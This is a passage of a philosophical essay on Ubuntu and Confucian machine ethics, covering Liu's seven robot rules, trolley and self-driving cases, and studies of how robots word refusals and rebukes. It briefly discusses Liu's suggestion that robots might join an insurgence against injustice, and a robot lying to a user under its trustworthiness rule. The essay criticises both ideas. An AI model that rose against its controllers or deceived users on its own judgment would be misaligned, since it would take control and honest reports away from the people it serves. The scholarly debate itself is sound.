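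Wiredu answers the usual objections to the golden rule with Gensler's test of consent. He takes the rule, understood this way, to be morality in the strict sense, which is the same everywhere. He regards everything else as custom, which can differ without anyone being wrong. He tests this distinction on polygamy. A traditional Ghanaian man about to take a second wife should ask whether, if he were in a wife's place, he would accept a husband doing the same. Wiredu believes the man could sincerely say yes, and concludes that the missionaries who condemned polygamy as immoral were imposing a custom of their own.

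The man's answer also depends on which wife he imagines being. He will consent easily if he pictures himself as a wife who grew up with the custom and approves of it, but he may not if he pictures himself as one who hates the idea. Wiredu's rule requires him to reverse the situation exactly, but it doesn't specify which wife's situation to take.

Metz raised a related objection in the interview. A judge who imagines himself as the rapist on trial would want to go free, so the golden rule seems to require an acquittal. Wiredu answered that the judge should put himself in the other's position but think with his own mature mind, as one would with a child. The father with the curfew gave much the same answer. Metz replied that "mature" comes very close to "morally upright", in which case the rule depends on some other account of what is right. Wiredu thought Metz was confusing ordinary good sense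 with moral judgment, and that no principle could guide people who lacked good sense. He has a point about the need for good sense, but a sensible person may still not know whether a given punishment is fair.

Wiredu and Gyekye write mainly about the Akan of West Africa, Menkiti was Nigerian, and Ubuntu in the strict sense is southern African. Wiredu defended some generalisation by pointing to studies of Bantu languages that had found strikingly similar ideas of the person. Even so, his proverbs show only that African moral thought includes the reversal test, not that Ubuntu amounts to it.

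### The mother and the stranger

Wiredu told Eze and Metz about a calypso in which a man in a sinking boat can save his wife or his mother, but not both. He used the song in his classes to show that the golden rule doesn't cover every problem. The man would want to be saved whichever of the two he imagined being, so he can't use the rule to choose between them.

The moral theories differ more clearly if a stranger takes the wife's place. Suppose a woman can pull either her mother or a stranger out of the water. A utilitarian would count the two lives equally and probably favour saving the mother because of the daughter's grief. But if the stranger is a surgeon whose patients depend on him, a utilitarian would favour saving him. In Kantian theory, as Metz summarises it, an act is wrong when it degrades people's capacity for autonomy. The daughter degrades nobody's autonomy by failing to reach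 the second person in time, so she may save either. A Kantian can add a duty of gratitude to parents, but the autonomy test alone gives her no reason to choose her mother.

Metz doesn't discuss this case, but his principle gives the daughter a reason to choose her mother, because the two already share a life and care about each other. Weighing her mother against the stranger impartially would fail to honour that relationship, even if the stranger is a surgeon. But the stranger also has dignity as someone capable of community, so the daughter may not push him off a floating plank to make room for her mother.

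The principle is much less clear if there are five strangers. Honouring friendship is not the same as producing the most of it, so she doesn't automatically have to save the five. But she owes them solidarity too, and we can't tell from Metz's instruction to be as friendly as one can how much an existing tie should weigh against four extra lives.

In *An African perspective on the partiality and impartiality debate*, Molefe (2017) finds another answer in Wiredu's distinction between *an ethic*, a people's own code of conduct, and *ethics*, which is universal. Preference for one's family belongs to an ethic, while strict morality is impartial. On this view, the golden rule permits the daughter to save her mother because she can consent to other people saving theirs first, and custom then requires her to do so. If she saved the stranger instead, she would break with custom but do nothing immoral.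 On Metz's principle, she might well be doing wrong.

### Has Ubuntu had its day?

In 2013 Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in "The end of ubuntu" that the idea was no longer viable in politics or philosophy. They objected to "narratives of return", in which Africans lived in harmony until Europeans conquered them and can live authentically again now that they are independent. They pointed out that similar narratives had brought political and economic disaster elsewhere on the continent, and that such narratives leave no room for other ideas of what it is to be African. Their philosophical argument was that Ubuntu needs small communities whose members recognise and depend on one another. They held that industry and modern life have largely destroyed these communities, and that without them talk of Ubuntu only serves the elite.

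Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, agreed with Matolino and Kwindingwi about the narratives of return but denied that political misuse refutes a moral theory. Social Darwinists misused the theory of evolution, for example, but the theory is still true. He added that if philosophers have any influence on politicians, they can use Ubuntu to criticise them. He also saw no reason why people in Johannesburg could not live by the values that Matolino and Kwindingwi placed at the core of Ubuntu, such as caring, sharing and compassion. Hospitality did not depend on intimacy even in pre-colonial Africa, where villagers shared their best food with visitors they did not know.

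A government office is a harder case because officials treat their clients as numbers and make them follow rules they had no part in writing, which leaves little sense of "we" between them. Metz defends this distance. If officials favored the people they got along with, the state would fail to treat its residents as equals, and standard procedures are also the most efficient way to meet the needs of millions. He therefore argues that the state must give up some ubuntu in the form of close identification to produce much more in the form of care.

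That sounds like the reasoning he rejected in the case of the doctor, where a gain in friendly relationships was supposed to justify an unfriendly act. He can fairly reply that an impersonal queue is not a *very* unfriendly means. But he has also conceded that in large institutions the shared life weakens and mostly the care remains. Matolino and Kwindingwi had claimed that feelings of solidarity come from the shared life. Whether people keep caring for one another without it is a factual question, and the only evidence in this exchange is examples.

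Matolino defended the original position in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* (2015) and restated his doubts in *What Ubuntu Cannot Do for South Africa and Zimbabwe* (2023). Another reply to him and Kwindingwi, *Ubuntu, umuntu and ubuntu*, separates Ubuntu the philosophy from ubuntu the virtue, and both from *umuntu*, the human being, who has dignity. With these distinctions, a defender can admit that the virtue has become scarce in modern cities and still recommend the philosophy. A sceptic will ask how people can acquire the virtue in such cities.

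## What rules would a Confucian robot follow?

Liu has written Confucian rules for a robot, whereas Metz condensed Ubuntu into a single principle for people. Liu also describes how the robot should apply its rules in several emergencies, which makes her proposal easier to test than most. She sees Confucian ethics as more about character than rules, so she admits that turning it into a code takes a "liberal interpretation" of the *Analects*.

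### The seven rules

In the 2023 chapter each rule comes from a virtue that the *Analects* praises.

| | Virtue | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loyalty (*zhong*) | Fulfil its assigned role "first and foremost" |
| 2 | Reciprocity (*shu*) | Avoid bringing on people what they want least, when it has other options |
| 3 | Trustworthiness (*xin*) | Always speak and act in a trustworthy way |
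| 4 | Righteousness (*yi*) | Assess the situation flexibly and make the decision that suits it best |
| 5 | Humility (*gong*) | Always be humble in speech and demeanour |
| 6 | Respectfulness (*jing*) | Respect its task and the person it is talking to |
| 7 | Humaneness (*ren*) | Help people to improve morally, unless this would violate rules 1 and 2; refuse to help with projects that would bring out the evil in them or produce immorality |

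Rules 1, 2 and 7 repeat the three principles of 2017 word for word, and the other four are new. Rules 5 and 6 concern manners, and Liu wants them to rule out robots that swear or are flippant, insolent or defiant. Rules 3 and 4 leave much more to the robot's own judgment.

Liu contrasts rule 3 with a flat ban on lying. She thinks a lie is sometimes the more virtuous choice, so the robot should follow the example of trustworthy people instead. Suppose a violent man asks a robot receptionist whether his wife is in the building. A robot that may never lie can decline to answer, but he may infer from this that she is there. Under rule 3, the robot might instead say that she has gone home. Yet Liu also justifies the rule by people's need for robots that do not deceive them. The man is one of those people, and Liu doesn't say whose trust counts.

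For rule 4 she relies on *Analects* 4.10, where the superior person is neither for nor against anything absolutely and does what is right. She concludes that no principle holds in every situation, which is hard to reconcile with two rules that contain the word "always". Rule 4 also gives the robot no way to measure what is appropriate, so the robot's behaviour would depend almost entirely on the examples it had learned from.

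Liu explains that under Rule 7 the robot assists only when explicitly asked or commanded, and does not decide for itself what would be good for someone. A man who wants to drink less can ask the robot to lock up the wine, but the robot may not suggest it. Zhu and colleagues cite this rule to support robots that remonstrate with a human friend, or object openly when the friend is about to do wrong. As Liu explains it, however, the rule lets the robot refuse to help the friend but hardly supports giving advice that nobody asked for.

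### Wants for a machine that has none

Liu took the idea of the preference ordering, which stands in for the wants a robot lacks, from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam's 1967 essay "The Nature of Mental States" helped to found functionalism, which holds that a state is pain because of the part it plays in a system, such as responding to damage and causing avoidance, and not because of what the system is made of.

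Putnam imagined a machine with sensors that normally signal damage to its body, or dangerous temperatures and pressures. These signals rank very low in the machine's preference ordering, and an "inductive logic" lets it learn from experience. It would avoid damage much as an animal avoids pain. Liu keeps this design and also places harm to human beings at the low end of the ordering, next to the machine's own damage.

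Putnam's ordering is *partial*. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C, but some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. A robot might rank a bruise above a broken arm, and a rude remark above public humiliation, but have no ranking between the broken arm and the humiliation. If those are its only two options, rule 2 doesn't determine which to choose.

An ordering also doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. The robot can rank five deaths as worse than one, but without numbers it can't work out how large a risk of a broken arm is worth taking to spare someone a humiliation that is sure to happen. Once it multiplies numbers by probabilities and chooses the best total, it is reasoning much like the utilitarian robot that Liu rejects.

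Another problem is that the rule mentions only the "highest displeasure" and the "lowest preference", so taken literally it would let the robot do anything to people short of the worst. Liu clearly wants more than this, since she says that the robot should never harm a person by choice, inflict pain without due cause, or take away a prized possession without an overriding reason. But then the robot needs a ranking of causes and reasons, which she does not supply.

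The robot does not practise shu, because it never infers how to treat people from its own dislikes. A person who lost all her dislikes could no longer practise shu, since she would have no dislikes to reason from. But if an engineer deleted the robot's aversion to its own damage, it would treat people exactly as before, because harm to people has a separate entry in the ordering. This is probably for the best, because a robot's own needs, such as staying dry and charged, are a poor guide to what people need.

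Liu's robot therefore has the prohibition but not the method people use to arrive at it. She describes shu as involving "a psychological preparedness", and nothing in the ordering corresponds to that. This may not matter to someone who only wants machines that injure nobody, but the method also helps people with cases that nobody warned them about. A woman about to read out a colleague's private letter as a joke can stop because she realises that she would hate it if someone did the same to her. The robot will stop only if the ordering, or something it has learned, already covers the case.

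The ability to learn might bring the robot closer to Fingarette's version of shu, in which I imagine being you, with your tastes instead of mine. A robot that had learned which of its patients hate being helped into a coat would respect their dislikes better than many people do. But Liu describes a single scale of human preferences, not one for each person. To build a separate scale for each patient, the robot would have to gather a lot of personal information, which some patients would dislike.

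### The lever, the bridge and the car

Liu's answer to the trolley problem depends on the robot's role. A robot that drives the trolley or works for the railway should pull the lever, because its duty is to cause the least harm it can. A robot that happens to be passing has no duty under rule 1, and rule 2 favours inaction, so it leaves the lever alone and five people die. No robot may push the man off the footbridge, whatever its role.

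She sums up by saying that a Confucian robot would not harm anyone by its action, even if harm follows from its inaction. When both would lead to harm, she says, people should want robots to choose inaction. This summary fits the passer-by but contradicts her account of the robot driver, which kills someone by pulling a lever.

One could try to remove the contradiction by ranking the rules, putting either the duties of the role or the ban on harming by action first. The table uses Liu's assumption in the lever case that a railway robot's duty is to cause the least harm.

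| Case | If the role comes first | If not harming by action comes first | Liu's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway robot at the lever | Pull | Do not pull | Pull |
| Passer-by at the lever | Do not pull | Do not pull | Do not pull |
| Railway robot on the footbridge | Push | Do not push | Do not push |

Neither ranking gives all three of Liu's verdicts. The last row is a fair addition because, in her own version of the story, the robot on the footbridge is a safety inspector there to watch the trolleys.

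Another possible repair uses the phrase "when other options are available". The driver will kill people whichever track the trolley takes, so perhaps he has no other option in the relevant sense, and rule 2 doesn't apply. Philippa Foot, who devised the trolley problem in 1967, argued similarly that the driver has a duty not to kill the five and a duty not to kill the one, and does better to kill fewer. A passer-by who walks on kills nobody, which explains why he and the driver should act differently. But Liu also expects a railway supervisor to pull the lever, and this reading doesn't explain why, since the supervisor isn't driving the trolley.

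A better repair is to say that a role limits the means a robot may use as well as setting its aims. A railway inspector's job includes working the points but not throwing people off bridges. This would fit the 2017 paper as 侯 (2022) summarises it in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese survey of Chinese work on AI ethics. In that summary, pushing the man breaks all three rules, including the one about roles. The repair is also in the spirit of Confucius's advice not to meddle in the affairs of someone else's office. But the verdict then depends on someone having written into the job description that an inspector may divert a trolley towards a person but may not push a person in front of one. The seven rules don't contain that distinction, but Kant's ban on using people merely as means does, and Liu had already granted that the ban settles the footbridge case.

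Liu also judges the Kantian robot, which can't decide whether to pull the lever, more harshly than her own, although the Confucian robot, as a passer-by, does nothing either and the same five people die. She can answer that her robot has a reason for holding back, whereas the Kantian one fails to reach a decision. Her reason concerns powerful machines more than trolleys, since people can more easily control a robot that keeps to its role than one that steps in wherever it calculates a benefit. That is a sensible argument for caution, but it doesn't show that leaving the five to die is right.

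Liu compares rule 2 with Asimov's First Law and considers her rule more flexible. When a robot must decide whether to pull the lever, though, it matters more that her rule lacks Asimov's ban on letting a human being come to harm "through inaction".

The self-driving car case shows how much depends on the description of the role. Liu says that the car's duty is to ensure safe driving for its driver, so it must not sacrifice the driver by hitting a tree to save a school bus or several pedestrians. The trolley driver also controls a vehicle but has to consider everybody on the tracks, while the car has to consider only the person inside it. Rule 1 doesn't explain this difference. If a manufacturer defined the car's role as driving safely for everyone on the road, the same rule might require it to hit the tree.

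Liu's examples also differ in a way that matters for rule 2. In one, an out-of-control school bus is about to crash into the car, which could escape only by hitting the median and putting its own driver at risk. In the pedestrian example, the car itself is presumably heading towards the pedestrians. If it stays on course, it runs them over, which looks very much like harming people by its own action.

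Wu Tongli, one of two Chinese critics whom 侯 discusses, objected in 2020 that Liu doesn't consider that a self-driving car might well prioritise a pregnant woman or a child on the road over its passengers. Wu blames the thought experiments, which remove such details from the start. The survey by Bonnefon and his colleagues doesn't settle the matter in Liu's favour either, since people thought a car that doesn't put its passengers first was more moral.

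Sui and Sunday Grève also argue for a Confucian algorithm for self-driving cars. They apply it to a neglected kind of trolley problem, support this with a psychological study, and outline the mathematics, engineering and legal arrangements the algorithm would need. Liu has so far worked out only verdicts, so an engineer who accepted all of them would still have to invent a procedure for reaching them.

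### The child at the well

The other Chinese critic, Fang Xudong, thinks that putting the role first could make a robot morally indifferent. He cites a passage in which Mencius says that anyone who saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. People feel this, and try to help, even when their role doesn't require it.

Suppose a delivery robot is passing. Rule 1 gives it no duty to the child. Rule 2 allows it to catch the child, since that harms nobody, but doesn't require it. Rule 7 concerns moral improvement and applies only on request. Fang was writing in 2020 about the three principles of 2017, and the robot could roll past the child without breaking any of those. The 2023 version handles the case better, because catching the child is plainly appropriate and rule 4 would therefore require it, unless the instruction to fulfil its role "first and foremost" means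 that the robot must deliver the parcel on time. Rule 4 is the best reply to Fang in Liu's code, though Liu doesn't present it as one.

Fang's second objection is that designers could stop robots from acting on their own judgment only by keeping their intelligence so low that they would be ordinary machines. This objection is weaker, because a robot can be capable of much more than it has authority to do, just as a brilliant surgeon still needs the patient's consent to operate.

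Wu mainly objects that Liu has oversimplified the Confucian virtues. He thinks that zhong, shu and ren all concern a changing relationship between an individual and a community, in which people act according to the context. He says Liu reduces zhong to keeping to a role, shu to a list of forbidden acts, and ren to asking permission before doing good and a ban on assisting evil. He calls her position a kind of "ideal rule-ism", which assumes that designers can write one rational system of rules for every moral situation and that a robot will stay out of moral danger as long as it follows them strictly.

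This describes the 2017 version better than the later one, which includes learning and denies that any principle is universal. But Wu is right about ren. In *Analects* 6.30, people start from their own wish to succeed and help others succeed, without needing to be asked. Liu has a good reason for the restriction, since a powerful machine that decides how to improve people could be dangerous. But that reason supports giving robots a smaller virtue than ren, which she calls the most essential feature to build into them.

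Seok (2024), in *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, raises a related worry from *Analects* 2.12, where Confucius says that the noble person is not a vessel. On this view, someone who merely contains a set of correct rules is not yet virtuous. Seok therefore wants an AI system to acquire its dispositions by playing a particular role among people, such as adviser or companion, instead of starting from a list of rules. Liu's hybrid includes some learning, so Seok and Liu disagree mainly about how much the designer should settle beforehand.

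### Which rule gives way?

Rule 7 is the only rule with a stated exception, and the exception is badly worded. The robot must assist people unless doing so would violate rules 1 *and* 2. Read literally, this lets the robot withhold help only when helping would violate both rules, though Liu surely means either. The exception also covers only the duty to help, so the duty to refuse help has no exception as written.

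Liu says in her conclusion that the robot's primary duty is to its role, and that no other decision may violate this duty. That seems to put rule 1 above everything, including the duty to refuse. If rule 1 always takes priority, a robot that a company uses to frighten old people into paying debts they don't owe should frighten them. Liu would presumably reply that a role is also a moral assignment, so nobody can assign a role like this one. But then the robot has to judge whether its role is proper before it can apply rule 1.

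The four rules added in 2023 are unranked, which matters most for rule 4. If rule 4 can override rule 1, a passer-by robot might decide that pulling the lever is appropriate after all. Otherwise, rule 4 only fills the gaps that the other rules leave.

Liu argues that people may want some things, such as radical injustice, even less than physical harm. Surprisingly, she therefore finds it conceivable that robots with the right role and preference ordering could join an insurgence against injustice and abuse. Yet she recommends the same rule as a safeguard against robots that would intentionally sacrifice a human being for *any* greater good. That safeguard is hard to reconcile with an uprising in which robots accept physical harm to some people for the sake of justice. Rules 5 and 6 would also require robots never to be defiant, which is hard to reconcile with joining an insurgence at all.

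She distrusted Asimov's later law because "humanity" is an abstract notion that people have used to justify eugenics and ethnic cleansing. The same objection applies here, because "injustice" is hardly less abstract and both sides in a civil war usually claim to be fighting it. The robot would join whichever side its ordering favoured, and a government that bought such robots would presumably have them treat disorder as worse than injustice.

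Liu leaves out filial piety, the devotion of children to their parents, although it is a central Confucian virtue. She argues that it grows out of the natural human family, which robots don't have, and that loyalty, humility and respectfulness already cover what would be useful in it. She also thinks it would be dangerous for a robot to have a special set of responses towards its designer or adoptive parents.

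The argument about danger is convincing, because nobody else would be safe with a robot that put its maker's wishes above theirs. But leaving out filial piety doesn't remove favouritism from the code, since Liu's car already puts its driver ahead of everyone else on the road. The car at least protects whoever is sitting in it. A household robot that followed rule 1 and served one family for twenty years would come much closer to the exclusive attachment she wants to avoid.

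The omission also creates a problem for the Confucian side of the project. In *Analects* 1.2 a disciple calls devotion to parents and elders the root of humaneness. On that view, people learn to care about strangers by first caring about their families. A robot without a family would have to learn humaneness from examples of people's conduct.

### Asking the public

Liu has also worked on what a robot should do when virtues conflict. She won an Andrew Carnegie fellowship for the project in 2019, and in March 2022 she launched an online survey with Yu Bai, a computer engineer at her university. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, she told prospective participants that she first needed to find out which virtues people consider more important. Her examples were conflicts between loyalty and humaneness, between honesty and loyalty, and between obedience and righteousness.

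The survey has four sets of dilemmas about robots that assist a suicide, care robots that lie, rescue robots that must choose whom to save, and disaster-relief robots that receive immoral orders. Participants could answer in English, Spanish or Chinese, and each set took about ten minutes. Liu recruited people through a philosophy blog and asked them to pass the link on to students, friends and family. Because participants selected themselves, people who enjoy moral puzzles were probably overrepresented, and the answers can't show what patients in general want from a care robot.

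In *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Care Robots and Confucian Virtue Ethics*, Liu (2022) reported part of the results and argued that Confucian virtues could meet the expectations people had expressed. "Human in the loop" is a machine learning term for having people supply or correct the examples from which a machine learns. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, cites Liu's proposal that programmers set up an environment in which the machine learns to act in ethically permissible ways. According to Di Toro, Liu also argues that robots could preserve human ethical diversity, drawing on the Confucian idea of harmony, which does not require everyone to be alike. One care robot might then put honesty before loyalty and another the reverse. That would respect people's differences, but patients would need to know which priorities their robot had.

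The survey and the seven rules don't fit together easily. The 2023 chapter answers one of the survey's questions without consulting anyone: a health-care robot should keep to its role, and so should neither judge that a patient's life is not worth keeping nor assist with euthanasia when a patient wants it. Liu's reason for choosing Confucian virtues over other lists would also make a poll irrelevant. She calls Confucianism a "moral elitist" form of virtue ethics because it aims to produce superior people, and she wants robots to be morally better than the people who build them. A robot that learned its priorities from a survey would be about as good as the people who answered it. If most of them thought that a disaster-relief robot should obey an immoral order, rule 7 would still require it to refuse, and Liu would have to choose between the survey result and the rule.

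## What do people and robots owe each other in Confucian role ethics?

Liu's robot helps people improve only when they ask. Zhu's group in Colorado gives robots a more active role, modelled on the Confucian friend who remonstrates. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* that a robot should sometimes rebuke people, even though rebukes are impolite.

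### The argument for rebuking

The argument starts from experiments on how robots influence people. The roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz found in 2014 that a robot's refusals and displays of distress could persuade people to abandon a course of action. Robots can also influence people by accident. In studies by two of the group's members, participants read about or watched a person telling a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room that had two. The robot asked which one, which implied that destroying a computer was acceptable. Afterwards participants believed more strongly that the robot considered the act permissible, and they also considered it more permissible themselves.

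Zhu and colleagues conclude that if a robot ignores the fact that a request violates a moral norm, it may weaken that norm. The robot should therefore check whether a request is permissible before asking for clarification. It could also deliberately use its influence to strengthen the norm.

The argument so far supports objecting, and Confucian friendship adds a reason to *blame*. A good friend cares what sort of person you are becoming, and merely pleasing you while you go wrong is a moral failure. Confucius was suspicious of people with "a clever tongue" (*Analects* 1.3). A robot that works with someone for years, such as a care robot for a child or an old person, would have a friend's duty to remonstrate, even when that is impolite.

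Suppose an office worker tells a robot to imitate a colleague's stammer over the loudspeaker. The robot's rebuke may appeal to *shu* by reminding him that he wouldn't want anyone to mock him. It may also make him ashamed. Mencius thought people are born with four tendencies that can grow into virtues, and that one of them, the "heart of shame," can grow into righteousness. Over time, the worker should learn to blame himself, so that the robot no longer needs to rebuke him.

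The first half of this argument is stronger. A robot that seems to go along with a bad request is a real danger, but any clear refusal removes that danger, and a robot can refuse to mock the colleague without blaming anyone. The case for blame depends on shame being good for people. Elder (2023) points out in *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* that many philosophers and psychologists writing in English presume that shame is largely destructive, while Confucian philosophers associate it with moral development. Zhu and colleagues report no experiment in which a robot's rebuke made anyone more virtuous, and they call for research on the question. *Shu* is also a reason for caution, because people who make bad requests dislike humiliation as much as anyone else.

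In *Shifting Perspectives*, a commentary on the article, Gunkel (2020) welcomed its change of approach, since most work on robot morals gets stuck on what an individual machine needs to count as a moral agent. The article still takes up that question in part, proposing the ability to rebuke as one criterion for artificial moral agency.

### What the robot must detect, judge and phrase

The robot has to recognise a wrong before it happens. Zhu and colleagues follow the Confucian thinker Wang Fuzhi (1619–1692), who held that a slightly selfish desire will recede if blame comes immediately. They also cite *Analects* 3.21, where Confucius advises against criticising what is past. But early blame makes mistakes more likely, because the robot has little evidence besides the request. Someone who asks a robot to fetch a wallet from a desk may own the wallet. *Blame, What is it Good For?* (2014),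 an earlier argument for giving robots the capacity to blame, warns that deceptive people or mistaken perceptions can lead even a perfect ethical reasoner to bad outcomes. A mistaken refusal makes the owner fetch the wallet himself, whereas a mistaken rebuke accuses him of theft.

Next the robot must judge whether blame would help. On the Confucian view, people should blame a friend only if they expect it to make the friend reflect. The robot would need a theory of mind, meaning a model of what the other person believes and wants, and some form of empathy, which engineers usually treat as recognising and responding to signs of emotion. Working models of both exist, but many do simpler jobs, such as tracking what a teammate knows or is looking at. Predicting whether a rebuke will make a particular person reflect is much harder. The article's reviewers noted that a polite hint may work better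 on a reflective person, and that Confucians would not encourage a son to rebuke his father. The authors replied that robots rarely take the role of a son, but left open whether a robot could tell such situations apart.

The robot also has to judge when to stop. Confucius advised stopping when friends will not listen, and a robot could follow that advice by dropping the subject while still refusing the request. Zhu and colleagues would have the robot show less concern with strangers than with its own teammates, partly because it has less information about the strangers.

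Finally, the robot has to decide how bluntly to word its rebuke. Kronrod and colleagues (2012) found that blunt statements persuade people who already agree that an issue matters, while polite ones work better on people who are not yet convinced. Someone who makes a bad request may well be unconvinced, so a blunt rebuke may not persuade them.

### How people want a robot to refuse

Three studies from the Colorado laboratory tested the wording of refusals. They use the idea of "face" from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, which is people's wish for others to approve of them and their wish to be free to act. A refusal or rebuke threatens one or both wishes.

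Jackson, Wen and Williams (*Tact in Noncompliance*, 2019) showed 58 online participants videos of a humanoid robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot replied with a pointed question (was the student sure she should be asking?) or a rebuke ("It's wrong!"). Every participant rated all four combinations of request and reply.

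Participants thought the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and only this combination clearly made the robot less likeable. The Bayes factor was 96, meaning that the data were 96 times as probable if likeability had fallen as if it had not. There was weak evidence that participants found the question too mild for the wallet (a Bayes factor of 2.7), but this mismatch did not make the robot less likeable. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the gentle side. The researchers had also expected the rebuke to make it seem less permissible for the robot to comply, but it made no meaningful difference. The Confucian argument depends on blame strengthening norms, and in this study the rebuke strengthened the norm no more than the question did.

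In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) ran a laboratory study with 31 people from their university. Each played "Riley", who is building a circuit with "Sam" and a robot. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to do one of four things: reveal the code Sam will use to collect his pay, take five minutes off the team's time, agree that Sam is incompetent, or play a harmless prank on him. The robot had four ways of replying to each request, and every participant went through all sixteen combinations. In a 2026 follow-up, *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues showed videos of the same scenes to 200 people online, four videos each. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

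| Robot's reply | Effective, 2024 | Appropriate, 2024 | Effective, 2026 | Appropriate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt: "that is absolutely wrong" | 5.32 | 5.11 | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Familiar: "Hey friend", then a teasing question | 4.12 | 4.62 | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Formal: an apology, then "we don't ask such things" | 5.00 | 5.85 | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Vague: "What a thing to say" | 3.65 | 4.62 | 4.05 | 5.14 |

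In both studies, people preferred the two direct replies, blunt and formal. Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", meaning that the robot should match its harshness to the offence but use only direct language. It should be blunt about cheating or tampering with pay, and formal about insults and pranks.

The results support the advice to be direct better than the advice to match the reply to the request. In 2024, the best reply depended somewhat on the request. The blunt reply scored 5.77 for appropriateness when Riley wanted the pay code but only 4.45 when he insulted Sam. Even so, the formal reply scored higher for appropriateness on all four requests. In the larger study, the effectiveness ratings were about eight times as probable if the choice of reply did not need to vary with the request than if it did, and the evidence on appropriateness was inconclusive. A robot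 that always gave the formal reply would apparently have done about as well as one that adjusted its replies.

Participants in both studies also judged that the blunt reply came closest to matching the wrongness of the request and that the formal one was too polite for it, yet they found the formal one more appropriate. People may want robots to be milder than the offence deserves, which counts against blame-laden rebukes. It doesn't count against a Confucian robot as such, because in the formal reply the robot also mentions its duty and what "we" do on this team, which is closer to *li* than to blame. But each style had only one wording, so we can't tell whether the apology, the duty or the "we" made the difference. The ratings of effectiveness are also guesses about a fictional Riley, and nearly all of the online participants were North American.

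The online participants also wrote down what else they would want to know. About 65 asked about context, such as whether Riley had made requests like this before. Sixteen were uneasy about the power the organisation had given the robot over its workers. About 20 mentioned the data the robot collected, and some of them asked whether it would report Riley to someone else. Mott and colleagues concluded that designers should settle such concerns before refining the robot's phrasing. Role ethics explains well why people asked, since an objection from a friend is a different act from the same objection by management's informer.

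A Confucian friend might raise an objection with Riley directly and tell nobody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* retells *Analects* 13.18, in which a governor mentions a man who reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that in his village, fathers and sons show their uprightness by covering up for each other. But a robot is not anyone's son, and if Riley had managed to take Sam's pay, Sam would have a strong claim to be told.

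### Why not simply imitate human speech?

*The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) argues that designers should not try to avoid all this by training a robot on human conversation and letting it talk as people do. The matador's "bull" is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech meant to affect the listener without regard for whether it is true. Williams and colleagues had in mind language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, which produced statistically likely text. They call this "fabrication by imitation". A chatbot that tells diners the wrong opening hours does little harm, but wrong medical advice can kill. Because robots are so persuasive, Williams and colleagues consider every conversation with one potentially a matter of safety.

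They offer three alternatives. The first is to build roles into the robot's reasoning. Of the five classical Confucian relationships they keep only friendship, and they add owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, expert and novice, and teammates. A norm then has the form

relationship ∧ conditions ⇒ action

so that a robot which is Ana's tutor, during a test, withholds the answers. Each part carries two numbers that express uncertainty. If "Ana is my student" has the interval [0.6, 0.9], the evidence supports it to degree 0.6 and counts against it to degree 0.1, and the remaining 0.3 is undecided.

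The second alternative concerns only speech. The robot says that a good friend would not take Sean's wallet, whatever reasoning led it to refuse. Under the third, the robot's behaviour need only serve Confucian aims, such as getting people to reflect, whatever its reasoning or wording. Williams and colleagues think Liu's principles are useful here as questions for designers but unlikely to work as code.

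The first alternative is less distinctively Confucian than it appears. The formula doesn't specify which action a role requires, and Williams and colleagues suggest that designers might work this out with a utilitarian calculation or a list of duties. The role then determines whose interests or which duties the robot considers, and one of the theories that the Confucian approach was meant to replace determines the action.

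Their picture of language models is also out of date. Developers now train a model further after the imitation stage, rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. The resulting chatbots routinely refuse unethical requests and explain why, and they can take on the role of tutor from a written description, without a hand-built table of relationships. So a designer who starts from imitation no longer gets a machine without moral restraint.

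Frankfurt's complaint still partly applies. Williams and colleagues had already extended it to text that is "most likely to be rewarded", and an answer that raters like may still be false. They also require a robot's speech to rest on reasoning someone can verify, which is hard for a chatbot to achieve. It can say that a good tutor would not give out the answers, but that reason may have little to do with why it refused. Their own second alternative also allows the stated reason to differ from the actual cause, as they admit when they discuss how it reduces transparency. This may matter to listeners, since some participants in the 2026 study wanted to know whether the robot worked from rules or from data.

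### Rites instead of rights

All of these duties fall on the robot. *Should Robots Have Rights or Rites?* (2023), by the business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler, considers whether people owe the robot anything in return. Carnegie Mellon University, where Kim teaches, notes in its announcement that corporations already have some constitutional rights and animals have some legal protection, so rights for robots are conceivable. Kim and Strudler recommend against such rights and would "grant only role-obligations", in the passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Confucian Proposal of Robots as Rites-Bearers Not Rights-Bearers*. They argue that rights are often adversarial and that conflict between humans and robots is a concern. A Confucian moral agent bears rites instead. Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?* explains the underlying idea that people can think of their interests as shared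 with others and become better by taking part in proper rituals.

Rites normally bind everyone who takes part. If a care robot serves a patient's meals and the patient kicks it for fun, a Confucian could say that he has behaved badly in his role as a patient, even though he has not violated any right of the robot's. That would give people a reason to treat robots decently without having to settle whether robots have minds.

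The words "only role-obligations" suggest a more one-sided arrangement, in which the robot has obligations to people but they have none to it. This is close to Joanna Bryson's view, which Zhu (2023) discusses in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Bryson holds that robots should be servants whom people own, and that people should not hold robots responsible for their actions. Such an arrangement wrongs nobody if the robot has no interests of its own. But if a robot could suffer, it would need claims against the people who made it suffer, which this arrangement does not provide. The adversarial character of rights would then be an advantage.

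### When is an unequal relationship acceptable?

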